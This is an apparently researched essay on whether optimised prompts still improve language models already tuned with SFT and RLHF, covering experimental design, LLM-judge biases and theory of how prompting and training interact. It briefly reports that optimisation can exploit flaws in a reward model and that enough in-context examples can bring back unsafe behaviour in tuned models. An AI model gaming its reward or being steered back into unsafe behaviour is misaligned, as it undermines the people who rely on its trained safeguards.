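# Whether prompt optimisation still improves language models that have had supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

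## Alignment by training and alignment by prompt

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. They then train it again, on much less data, so that it does what its users and makers want. This second round is the usual way to align a model, and it mainly consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better.

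Another family of methods changes the text that a model reads before it answers and leaves its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. A user who adds "keep it short" to a request does this by hand. Prompt optimisation automates it with a program that tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the ones that raise a score. Researchers often propose it as a substitute for training, but nearly every model that the public uses has already been through SFT and RLHF. It is therefore more practical to ask whether a better prompt still improves a model after that training.

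### One request, before and after training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, is a base model, so it has only learned to predict text. It names the president correctly, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders, and ends with a note on which weekday 2009 began. This is a good prediction, since many web pages about 2006 read like that. For the same reason, a base model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy.

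SFT changes the format. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and train the model to predict the response with the same loss function as before:

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the next token of the good response, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. The loss skips the tokens of the request, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. After SFT, the request about 2006 might get the answer "George W. Bush." and then a stop. (That answer is invented, to fill the middle step.)

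SFT is limited, though, because it pushes the model towards one given response, token by token, and never shows it a worse one. RLHF compares whole responses. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, illustrates this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One response describes how the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing". The other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Both are true and answer the request. Almost anyone can pick the better one for a child, but a rule that does this is hard to write, so RLHF learns from people's choices instead.

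The second model in Lambert's comparison, Tülu 3 405B, is the Llama base model after SFT, preference training and some further reinforcement learning. It answers, "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." It then adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Lambert credits SFT with the reliable question-and-answer format and RLHF with the tone and polish of the answers, but one response from the fully trained model cannot show which stage produced which trait.

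A model that has had SFT, RLHF or both is a tuned model. Vendors usually put "chat" or "instruct" in its name.

### Two ways to train on preferences

Reinforcement learning maximises a number, but human raters supply only comparisons. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that takes a request x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). It models the chance that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. Those choices are noisy. The raters who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

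Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues then ran against the reward model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

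maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL measures how far the model π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the one that came out of SFT, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In their survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) write that PPO needs a lot of computing power and many samples, and that its training is so unstable that good settings are hard to find.

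Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For the model that maximises the objective above, the reward of a response equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the request. When we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same request, that term cancels, and what remains goes straight into the preference formula:

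loss = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Training raises the probability of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻, measured against the reference model. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance and is far cheaper to run. But it can easily overfit the preference pairs, as Gao and colleagues also report.

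Models described as "tuned" vary widely in how they were trained, and the variation has grown. By Lambert's rough count, Ouyang and colleagues used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference examples in 2022, while Tülu 3 used about a million of each in 2024. Developers now also add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a test replaces the reward model. A result about prompts on a lightly tuned model from 2023 may therefore not hold for models in use today.

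### What a prompt can change

A model with fixed weights computes the probability of a response given everything before it, so changing the prompt changes the probabilities. In chat software, as Lambert explains, a template labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant) and joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues.

The system prompt comes at the start of that sequence and holds instructions for the whole conversation. Developers use it to supply facts like the date, to patch unwanted behaviour, or to set a chatbot's manner, as in Lambert's example of telling one to talk like a pirate. In-context examples are sample requests with good answers, which the developer places before the real request for the model to imitate. For the question about 2006, these might be two other history questions, each answered with a name and one sentence of background.

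The remaining option is to reword the user's request. For example, "The president of the United States in 2006 was" could become "Who was the US president in 2006, and what was he best known for that year?" A developer can write a system prompt once and reuse it, but every request needs its own rewording, so this approach needs a program that rewrites requests as they arrive.

All of these effects last only while the prompt is present. A prompt can give the model a fact, but it doesn't change the weights.

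### How prompt optimisation works

Most methods run some version of the same loop, starting from a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant".

1. Propose: a language model, the optimiser, writes several variations on the current prompt, often after reading criticism of the answers that it produced.
2. Answer: the model under study responds to a set of sample requests with each candidate prompt in place.
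3. Score: a program checks the answers where there is a right one. Elsewhere a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model that stands in for human raters) grades them.
4. Keep: the best candidate, or the best few, go through to the next round.
5. Repeat, until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

The methods differ mostly in how they search. A greedy search keeps one prompt per round, a beam search keeps several, and an evolutionary search mutates and recombines prompts.

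Ouyang and colleagues did a crude form of prompt optimisation by hand. They wanted the best possible prompt for plain GPT-3 so that they could compare it fairly with their trained models. Two of them each spent an hour looking for text to place before the user's instruction and submitted two candidates. They then used the reward model to choose the best candidate on a set of validation prompts.

That contest also shows how similar the two families are. Both search for whatever raises a score, training by changing weights and prompt optimisation by changing words, so both can end up exploiting a flaw in the score. PPO has a KL penalty to discourage this. The basic prompt loop has no such term, although changing the prompt can only alter a fixed model's behaviour so much.

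### What "tuning-free" means

Researchers call such methods tuning-free or training-free alignment. Gao and colleagues define it as alignment that leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. This includes prompting, but also methods that act on the output, such as adjusting token probabilities during generation or backing up and trying again when harmful text appears.

"Tuning-free" describes only the answering model. Black-box prompt optimisation (BPO), which Gao and colleagues classify as tuning-free, trains a separate model to rewrite users' requests. The search for a prompt may also depend on a much stronger model. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo both to write the candidate prompts and to evaluate the answers, for models as small as 7 billion parameters. GPT-4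 Turbo was itself tuned with human feedback, and some of the effect of that tuning presumably reaches the smaller model through the prompt, so "tuning-free" is a bit generous as a description of the whole system.

Singla and colleagues concede that the approach also requires extra computation, both to search for a prompt once per model and to process the additional tokens of a longer prompt on every request.

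### The question, and two others that resemble it

To test whether prompt optimisation still improves a tuned model, researchers can freeze the model and give it the same requests with an ordinary prompt and then with an optimised one. Only the prompt differs, so if the second answers are better, the prompt's gain adds to the gain from training. This effect is called "stacking" here.

Whether a prompted base model can beat a tuned one is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. In 2022 it seemed that it could not. Raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study ranked the PPO models first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the contest-winning prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest PPO-trained model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71%, so the prompt closed less than half of the gap. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that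 one constant prompt with a few examples significantly narrows the gap for newer base models, and Singla and colleagues report base models that outperform their tuned counterparts.

These findings are about replacing training with a prompt, and they leave open whether an optimised prompt also improves a model that is already tuned. A prompt might make a base model outperform its tuned version but add nothing to the tuned version, because training had already produced the same behaviour. A prompt too weak to bring a base model up to that level might still help the tuned model, which follows instructions more reliably. Singla and colleagues ran both comparisons, but their abstract leads with the base models, and a hurried reader could easily mistake those results for evidence that prompt optimisation improves tuned models.

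Prompting is often cheaper than training, but that is also a separate question from whether it improves a tuned model. Lambert puts the data budgets that kept many open research groups away from RLHF at roughly $100,000 to $1 million. That expense matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to train a model. Someone who already has a tuned model has already spent the money, so the prompt's improvement, if any, only needs to be worth the price of the prompt.

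Stacking prompt optimisation on top of tuning matters most to people who can reach a model only through an API, through which a company sells access to a model it runs on its own machines. These customers cannot change the weights unless the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and they usually cannot get the base model either. Singla and colleagues, for example, had no access to the base version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, so they could only apply their prompts to the tuned one. API customers can still run the whole optimisation loop, because it only requires sending text and reading the replies.

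However, such a customer may not see the whole prompt. Lambert notes that OpenAI and other providers let customers set a system message but can place higher-level instructions above it, and may not reveal them. In that case, the "ordinary prompt" in the comparison already includes instructions written by the provider, which the customer cannot remove.

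## How a claim of stacking is tested

Researchers can detect stacking by comparing the tuned model's scores with and without the optimised prompt. To find out whether the prompt and the training make the same improvements, they also need to compare an untuned model's scores with and without that prompt.

### The four-cell design

The full experiment tests each of two models with each of two prompts. The scores below are invented and could be the percentage of requests each combination handles well.

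| | Plain prompt | Optimised prompt | Prompt's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | A = 30 | B = 65 | +35 |
| Tuned model | C = 70 | D = 76 | +6 |

The interaction is the stacking gain minus the prompt's gain on the untuned model:

stacking = D − C = 76 − 70 = 6

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A) = 6 − 35 = −29

The optimised prompt improves the tuned model here, so it is worth using with that model. But it improves the untuned model far more, which suggests that training had already produced most of the prompt's benefit. The formula can also be written as (D − B) − (C − A), which gives the same −29 because training adds 40 points with the plain prompt and only 11 with the optimised one. We therefore can't tell from this number which of the two made the other redundant.

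If the gains were additive, the interaction would be zero and D would be 105, which is impossible for a percentage. Part of the negative interaction therefore comes from the scale's limit of 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit.

D can be much higher than A even when the gains do not stack. If D were 66, the tuned model with the optimised prompt would beat the untuned model with the plain one by 36 points, even though the optimised prompt had lowered the tuned model's score by four points.

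Published results can lead readers into this mistake. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced BPO, reports that DPO and BPO together raise win rates by around 30% for Vicuna, an open chat model, but this figure compares D with A. The paper also compares D with C, and that gain is much smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the win-rate difference (the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses) was 29.1 points for D over A but 12.8 for D over C.

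C beat A by 20.4 points in the same experiment, and 20.4 plus 12.8 is 33.2, not 29.1. Margins from head-to-head comparisons don't add up exactly, so they measure stacking well but the interaction only roughly. Cell A also has no base model, because Vicuna had already been through SFT. The experiment can still show whether BPO adds to preference training.

### How good the plain prompt is

A weak plain prompt makes any optimised prompt look good. It can also greatly change the interaction, as Singla and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B show. Their published averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, give an interaction of −1.92 when the plain prompt is a basic instruction with no examples, and −0.07 when it is the hand-written prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The same change of plain prompt reduces stacking from 0.29 to 0.19.

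Both calculations use the same models, optimised prompts and judge, but a reader could conclude from one that prompting and tuning overlap almost entirely, and from the other that they hardly overlap. The difference comes mostly from cell A, where a base model with only a basic instruction often fails to answer the question. Almost any decent prompt therefore produces a huge gain for the base model, while the tuned model doesn't need that help.

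Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. For someone who already has a tuned model, the useful comparison is with the prompt they would otherwise have used. That might be the vendor's default system prompt, or one that a competent person spent an hour writing, as in the contest that Ouyang and colleagues held for GPT-3.

The two prompts should also contain the same kinds of material. Singla and colleagues' optimised prompt included two in-context examples and their basic prompt had none, so the gain over the basic prompt mixes the effect of the search with that of having any examples. Adding two ordinary examples to the basic prompt would separate these effects.

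### Whether to search again for the tuned model

To test the tuned model, researchers can reuse the prompt they optimised for the untuned model or run the search again. The choice matters because optimised prompts often address the faults of a particular model. Singla and colleagues' search produced a prompt with a warning against repetition for the base version of Mistral 7B, and one with advice against technical jargon for gpt-3.5-turbo.

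If a prompt carried over from another model fails to help the tuned model, the search may have fixed problems that the tuned model doesn't have. A new search on the tuned model is the test most likely to show stacking. Carrying the prompt over is still a sensible test for a developer who has just switched models and wants to know if the old prompt is worth keeping.

Singla and colleagues searched for a new system prompt for each model but reused one pool of optimised examples. They also swapped system prompts, though only between base models. With the same optimised examples, Llama 2 70B scored 4.17 with a basic system prompt, 4.23 with its own optimised prompt and 4.19 with the one for Mistral. The swap lost most of the 0.06 that the model's own prompt had added, so the closeness of 4.19 to 4.23 does not show a successful transfer.

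For BPO, Cheng and colleagues trained one rewriter and applied it to every model without adjusting it to each one. This makes a positive result more impressive, though a negative one would be harder to interpret.

### Search budgets, test questions and repeated runs

If researchers do search again, cells B and D need the same budget, because a larger gain on one model may otherwise only reflect a longer search. The budget is easy to report. Singla and colleagues ran 20 rounds, kept two prompts per round and wrote three variations on each, for 120 candidates. Each candidate required one call to write it, one to answer a question with it and one to grade the answer. With 20 more calls to choose the grading criteria, the total was 380 calls per model.

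On Mistral 7B Instruct, an undirected search given the same 120 candidates scored 4.02, against 4.06 for their method. A greedy search that used less compute also scored 4.02. The choice of search method made very little difference, at least on this model.

The questions in the final test must be new, because a search that tries 120 prompts will find some that happen to suit the questions it used. Singla and colleagues drew 180 search questions from three datasets and excluded any that appeared in their 1,000-question benchmark. Cheng and colleagues used four test sets. One was held out from the data that supplied the rewriter's training examples, so its questions were new but similar to those examples. The other three came from outside that data and are the better test.

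Small test sets are noisy. One of those three has only 80 questions. If two systems are equally good and there are no ties, their win-rate difference will fall within about 22 points of zero in 95% of such tests. Pooling all 732 questions from the four sets narrows this to about 7 points. The interaction is noisier than stacking because it combines four scores instead of two. If the four are equally noisy and independent, measuring the interaction as precisely as stacking takes twice as many questions.

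The prompt search needs to be repeated along with the final test, because much of the chance variation may come from the search. Singla and colleagues graded the candidates in each round on a single question, so their choice of system prompt depended on 20 questions. A different 20 might have led to a different prompt. They report one result per setting, and without several complete searches it is hard to know whether a difference of 0.04 is more than chance.

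### Longer prompts and longer answers

An optimised prompt is usually much longer than "You are a helpful assistant". To check whether the optimiser's search mattered, researchers can write a control prompt of the same length, full of ordinary advice. If the optimised prompt beats the short prompt but not the control, the tuned model benefits from more instructions, but the search has added nothing.

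A test of stacking should also include a very short prompt as a control, because a single obvious sentence can produce a large stacking effect on a benchmark. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to "Answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

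Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic( model + φ · tanh(Δlength / s) + instruction )

The model term captures how good the two models are in general, and the instruction term captures how hard each request is. Δlength is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. Because tanh flattens out, the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

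With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the three instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control doesn't remove all of the gain from asking a model for more detail. That request still raised Claude 2.1's length-controlled score from 25.3% to 30.3%. An optimised prompt that gains five length-controlled points has therefore not clearly beaten a simple handwritten sentence asking for detail.

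Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a 2026 paper, describes an argument from earlier work that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If an optimised prompt makes a model include something useful that it would otherwise have left out, some of the "length effect" is a real improvement, so it makes sense to report both the raw and the corrected scores. The main results of Singla and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues are not corrected for length.

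### Do newer judges still prefer long answers?

The evidence on whether newer judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was a version of the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should call these ties. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter answer) to +1 (always choosing the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12.

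*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with human ratings, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both results could be right. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer also differs in accuracy and relevance, which can hide a preference for length. Soumik kept the content nearly fixed. A stacking test compares two answers by the same model to the same request, so it probably resembles his pairs more closely, although his sample of 50 pairs is small.

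People may like longer answers too. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings for 5,364 answers and compared them with those of nine LLM judges. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human ratings. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, defines length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus the human preference for it.

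Formatting looks like a more serious problem. Soumik also gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. All five judges favoured markdown, with scores from +0.10 to +0.76. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Optimised prompts often tell the model to organise its answers, which could raise its scores from these judges more than it would from people, and controlling for length would not correct for this.

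A lively tone could have a similar effect. Singla and colleagues found prompts that ask for storytelling, relatable examples and a conversational style, and their judge rated "engagement" as one of five qualities. It is still unclear whether people would rate the livelier answers as highly as the judge does.

### Judges that resemble the optimiser

LLM judges also tend to favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) by having them judge their own and one another's answers, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each family's judge supported that family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

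To measure whether judges favour answers from their own model family, Awuni and colleagues had to separate an interaction from a main effect, much as the four-cell design does. A Qwen judge that often picks Qwen answers may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better. When they simply compared how each judge treated the four families, Qwen appeared heavily biased (16 points) and Yi almost neutral (−0.4). When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the estimated bias was 7.6 points for both.

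This kind of bias varies a lot between judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting judge bias, reports that judges' preference for their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

In a stacking test, the same model writes the answers in C and D, so a judge's bias towards that model's family should largely cancel out. Bias towards the optimiser's family is a bigger worry. Singla and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite both the prompt and the examples, and used another version of it to judge the final results. The tuned model imitates the examples, so its answers may become more like GPT-4's, and a GPT-4 judge may then overrate them.

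This is plausible because Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the measured family bias by 61%. But they did not test optimised prompts, so the size of any such effect on stacking is unknown.

Singla and colleagues' optimiser and judge also shared criteria. The search could draw on all five qualities that the judge later rated, on the same scale from 1 to 5. It therefore seems to have tailored prompts to the test, though one check suggests otherwise. When they restricted the search to exactly the benchmark's criteria, Mistral 7B Instruct's scores fell slightly. Cheng and colleagues used a safer method, reporting verdicts from two unrelated judges, GPT-4 and Claude.

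### Scores near the top, and the order of answers

Rating scales do not separate prompts well when most answers are already good. Singla and colleagues left safety out of their main results because every method scored close to the maximum. On clarity, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 4.89 out of 5 with the basic prompt, so no prompt could have added more than 0.11. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Some judges' bias towards their own answers was about 0.02, comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

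Head-to-head comparisons have no such ceiling. They also match human preferences better than ratings of single answers do, according to earlier work cited in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). However, the judge may favour whichever answer comes first. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs.

Asking the judge again doesn't remove position bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave nearly the same verdicts when asked repeatedly but were still strongly biased by position. Cheng and colleagues randomised the order within each pair, which keeps the bias from helping one side but adds noise and pulls the results towards a draw. Judging each pair in both orders is better because it shows how many verdicts depend on the order.

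Even a good model judge only partly substitutes for human raters. Norman and colleagues calculate that a judge that agrees with human raters 85% of the time on MT-Bench scores about 0.48 after correcting for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What a convincing test would report

- Scores for C and D on the same questions, plus A and B if the claim is about overlap with training.
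- The full text of both prompts, and a second plain prompt by a competent person.
- Which model the search used, and how many candidates it tried for each cell.
- Results on questions from a different source than the search questions.
- The spread of D − C over several complete searches.
- Scores for a control prompt of the same length and for a one-sentence request for detail.
- Average answer lengths, with raw and length-controlled results.
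- Verdicts in both answer orders from a judge unrelated to the optimiser, and human ratings for a sample.

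## Why a prompt can still add something after training

The four-cell design can measure how far a prompt and training overlap, and a simple mathematical model of RLHF gives a starting point for explaining why they would. In this model, the gains from prompting and training add up exactly under two assumptions, and it is fairly easy to see what happens when either one fails.

### What ideal RLHF does to the odds

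The model that best meets the RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model, has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response's reward is β higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by e (about 2.72), so a small β lets small differences in reward change the model a lot. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

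Now put a prompt p before the request and compare a wanted response y₁ with an unwanted one y₂. When we take the log of the ratio of their probabilities, Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁ | p, x) / π*(y₂ | p, x)] = log [π_ref(y₁ | p, x) / π_ref(y₂ | p, x)] + [r(p, x, y₁) − r(p, x, y₂)] / β

The left side is the tuned model's log-odds. The first term on the right is the reference model's log-odds with the same prompt, and the second is what training adds. If the reward depends only on the request and the response, the second term does not depend on p, so training adds the same amount with any prompt. The prompt therefore adds the same amount to both models' log-odds, and the interaction between prompt and training is zero in log-odds.

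This assumes that the reward does not depend on the prompt, and that training reached the ideal solution for prompted requests too, including those with prompts that nobody had written yet.

Suppose a base model, which is also the reference model, shows some desired behaviour in 20% of its responses, and the tuned model shows it in 80%. Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of that behaviour, which multiplies the odds by 2.72.

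| | Plain prompt | Better prompt | Gain in log-odds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% (odds 0.25) | 40.5% (odds 0.68) | +1 | 20.5 |
| Tuned model | 80% (odds 4) | 91.6% (odds 10.87) | +1 | 11.6 |

The same push adds 20.5 points to the base model and 11.6 to the tuned one. The prompt and the training don't overlap at all in this example, but someone who looked only at the percentages would find an interaction of −8.9 points and might conclude that training had made part of the prompt redundant. The smaller gain is still worth having, since it cuts the tuned model's failures from 20% to 8.4%. If the tuned model had started at 99%, the same push would have added only 0.6 points, which would take thousands of test questions to detect.

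(Going from two responses to a whole behaviour requires one more simplification: all responses that show the behaviour earn one reward, and all the others earn another.)

### How close real models come to this

Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the match with Bayesian updating holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. In two sets of experiments on tuned models, however, the effects of training and prompting were close to additive.

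Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, measured how models pick up a behaviour as the number of in-context examples grows. They fitted a curve that separates a model's initial tendency towards the behaviour from how well it has learned the behaviour. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B had a weaker initial tendency towards unsafe behaviour than the base version, but enough examples could still bring that behaviour back. This is what the additive picture predicts, because training changes the starting point while context has about as much effect as before. A prompt can therefore make a tuned model's behaviour worse as well as better.

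Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, though, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. In their experiments on toy models, heavier DPO training also changed the shape of the curve, so every formula they tried fitted worse. Addition may therefore describe models trained with DPO less well.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested more directly whether a prompt's effect adds to another effect. They combined in-context examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They assumed that the two effects add in log-odds and predicted how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would give answers that matched a given personality. On held-out data, the predictions correlated at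 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This support is indirect because steering is not training, and the task was only to answer yes or no to statements.

### Where the sum breaks down

If the reward does depend on the prompt, the interaction in log-odds is no longer zero:

interaction = { [r(p, x, y₁) − r(p, x, y₂)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] } / β

Developers often want it to be positive. Suppose a system prompt asks for answers of two sentences, and raters mark down longer answers only when that instruction is present. RLHF then teaches the model to obey the instruction, so the prompt has a stronger effect than it had on the reference model. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 for obeying would raise the prompt's push from +1 to +2. In the example above, the tuned model would then rise from 80% to 96.7% instead of to 91.6%.

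Training can also make a prompt redundant, and SFT is more likely to do this than RLHF. The RLHF formula reweights the reference model's output probabilities, so the prompt's effect on those probabilities carries over to the trained model. SFT loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the training data, regardless of how it behaved before training. If 95% of the sample answers are polite whether or not the prompt includes "be polite", a fully trained model will be polite 95% of the time either way, and the instruction will have no effect. Actual SFT runs are short and probably leave some of the prompt's effect in place.

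Finally, a prompt can supply facts about the user or the setting that were missing from the training data. A shop's chatbot might guess that customers have 30 days to return a kettle when the shop allows 45. General preference training will not correct this, but one sentence in the prompt will, for a base model or a tuned one. An automatic search can add that sentence only if the fact appears in the material it works from, such as the reference answers; otherwise the shop's owner has to write it.

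### What Align-Pro proves

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, derive a limit on how far prompting can fall short of RLHF. In their set-up, a small language model called the prompter rewrites each request x as x′, and a frozen model π_F answers the new version. The shortfall is the average reward of the ideal RLHF model minus that of the frozen model with its prompter. It has two parts:

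shortfall = Δ₁ + Δ₂

Δ₁ = (ideal RLHF model's reward) − (frozen model's reward on the original request)

Δ₂ = (frozen model's reward on the original request) − (its reward on the rewritten one)

The prompter cannot change Δ₁, but it can make Δ₂ negative by improving the answers. Trivedi and colleagues train it to raise the reward, with a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from the initial prompter ρ₀. For the best prompter under that objective, ρ*, they prove that on average over requests

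shortfall ≤ r_max · TV(π*, π_F) + r_max · TV(π_F(· | x), π_F(· | x′)) − λ · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀)

Here r_max is the maximum reward, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. The first term measures how far the frozen model is from the RLHF ideal. The second measures how much the initial prompter's rewrites change the frozen model's answers, and the third accounts for improvement in the prompter.

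If the frozen model is already tuned, the first term is smaller. If its tuning had reached the ideal, that term and Δ₁ would both be zero, and the shortfall would equal Δ₂, which is the stacking gain with its sign reversed. This case matters most for stacking, although Trivedi and colleagues set it aside as irrelevant to their framework.

We can apply these terms to the earlier example by giving the wanted behaviour a reward of 1 and everything else 0. For the frozen base model, Δ₁ is 0.60 and Δ₂ is −0.205, so prompting falls short of RLHF by 0.395. For the frozen tuned model, Δ₁ is zero and Δ₂ is −0.116, so the prompted model gets more reward than the RLHF ideal. This can happen because the KL penalty lowers the ideal model's reward by keeping it close to the reference model, while the comparison counts only reward. A prompt can recover some of that lost reward, including any that comes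 from flaws in the reward model.

The theorem allows this gain but doesn't guarantee it, because it only limits how large the shortfall can be. Even without the first term, the second can be larger than the third, in which case the rewrites might do harm. For a finite set of possible rewrites, the third term also shrinks towards zero as λ does, which is when the prompter can be optimised most freely for reward. Trivedi and colleagues leave a lower limit on the shortfall to future work.

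The experiments are more encouraging. They paired a trained prompter with two frozen models that had already been tuned, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. GPT-4 compared answers with and without the prompter on 100 samples in each of 12 settings. Answers with the prompter won in 11 settings and tied in one, and the win-rate difference averaged about 30 points.

The baseline looks weak, though. Its answer to a question about the benefits and risks of heart surgery began by offering a "refined version of the text" for another language model. This is an odd opening for a medical answer, and it resembles the instruction that Trivedi and colleagues gave their prompters. The answer was also cut off before it reached the risks, and the judge marked it down for that. The average gain of 30 points may therefore be well above what the rewrites would add to a properly plain prompt.

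### The case for overlap

The main argument that prompts and training do the same job is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a model, LIMA, on about 1,000 examples with good results. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. A prompt can also select a style. If tuning and prompting do little else, a better prompt should add little to a model that already has a good style.

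*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports this by comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token. The tuned model writes an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model receives the same request and the answer so far, and the test records where it ranks the tuned model's token. For Llama 2 7B, across 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

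The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, like "However", "Here" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals, like "cannot" and "sorry". The base model usually also ranked the factual words in an answer first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

If tuning mostly adds a style, as this result suggests, a prompt might supply that style instead. The paper's prompting method, URIAL, places a system prompt and three in-context examples before every request. The answers in these examples open by welcoming the question, go through the points in detail, and end with a friendly summary and any safety warnings. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions on the paper's own benchmark.

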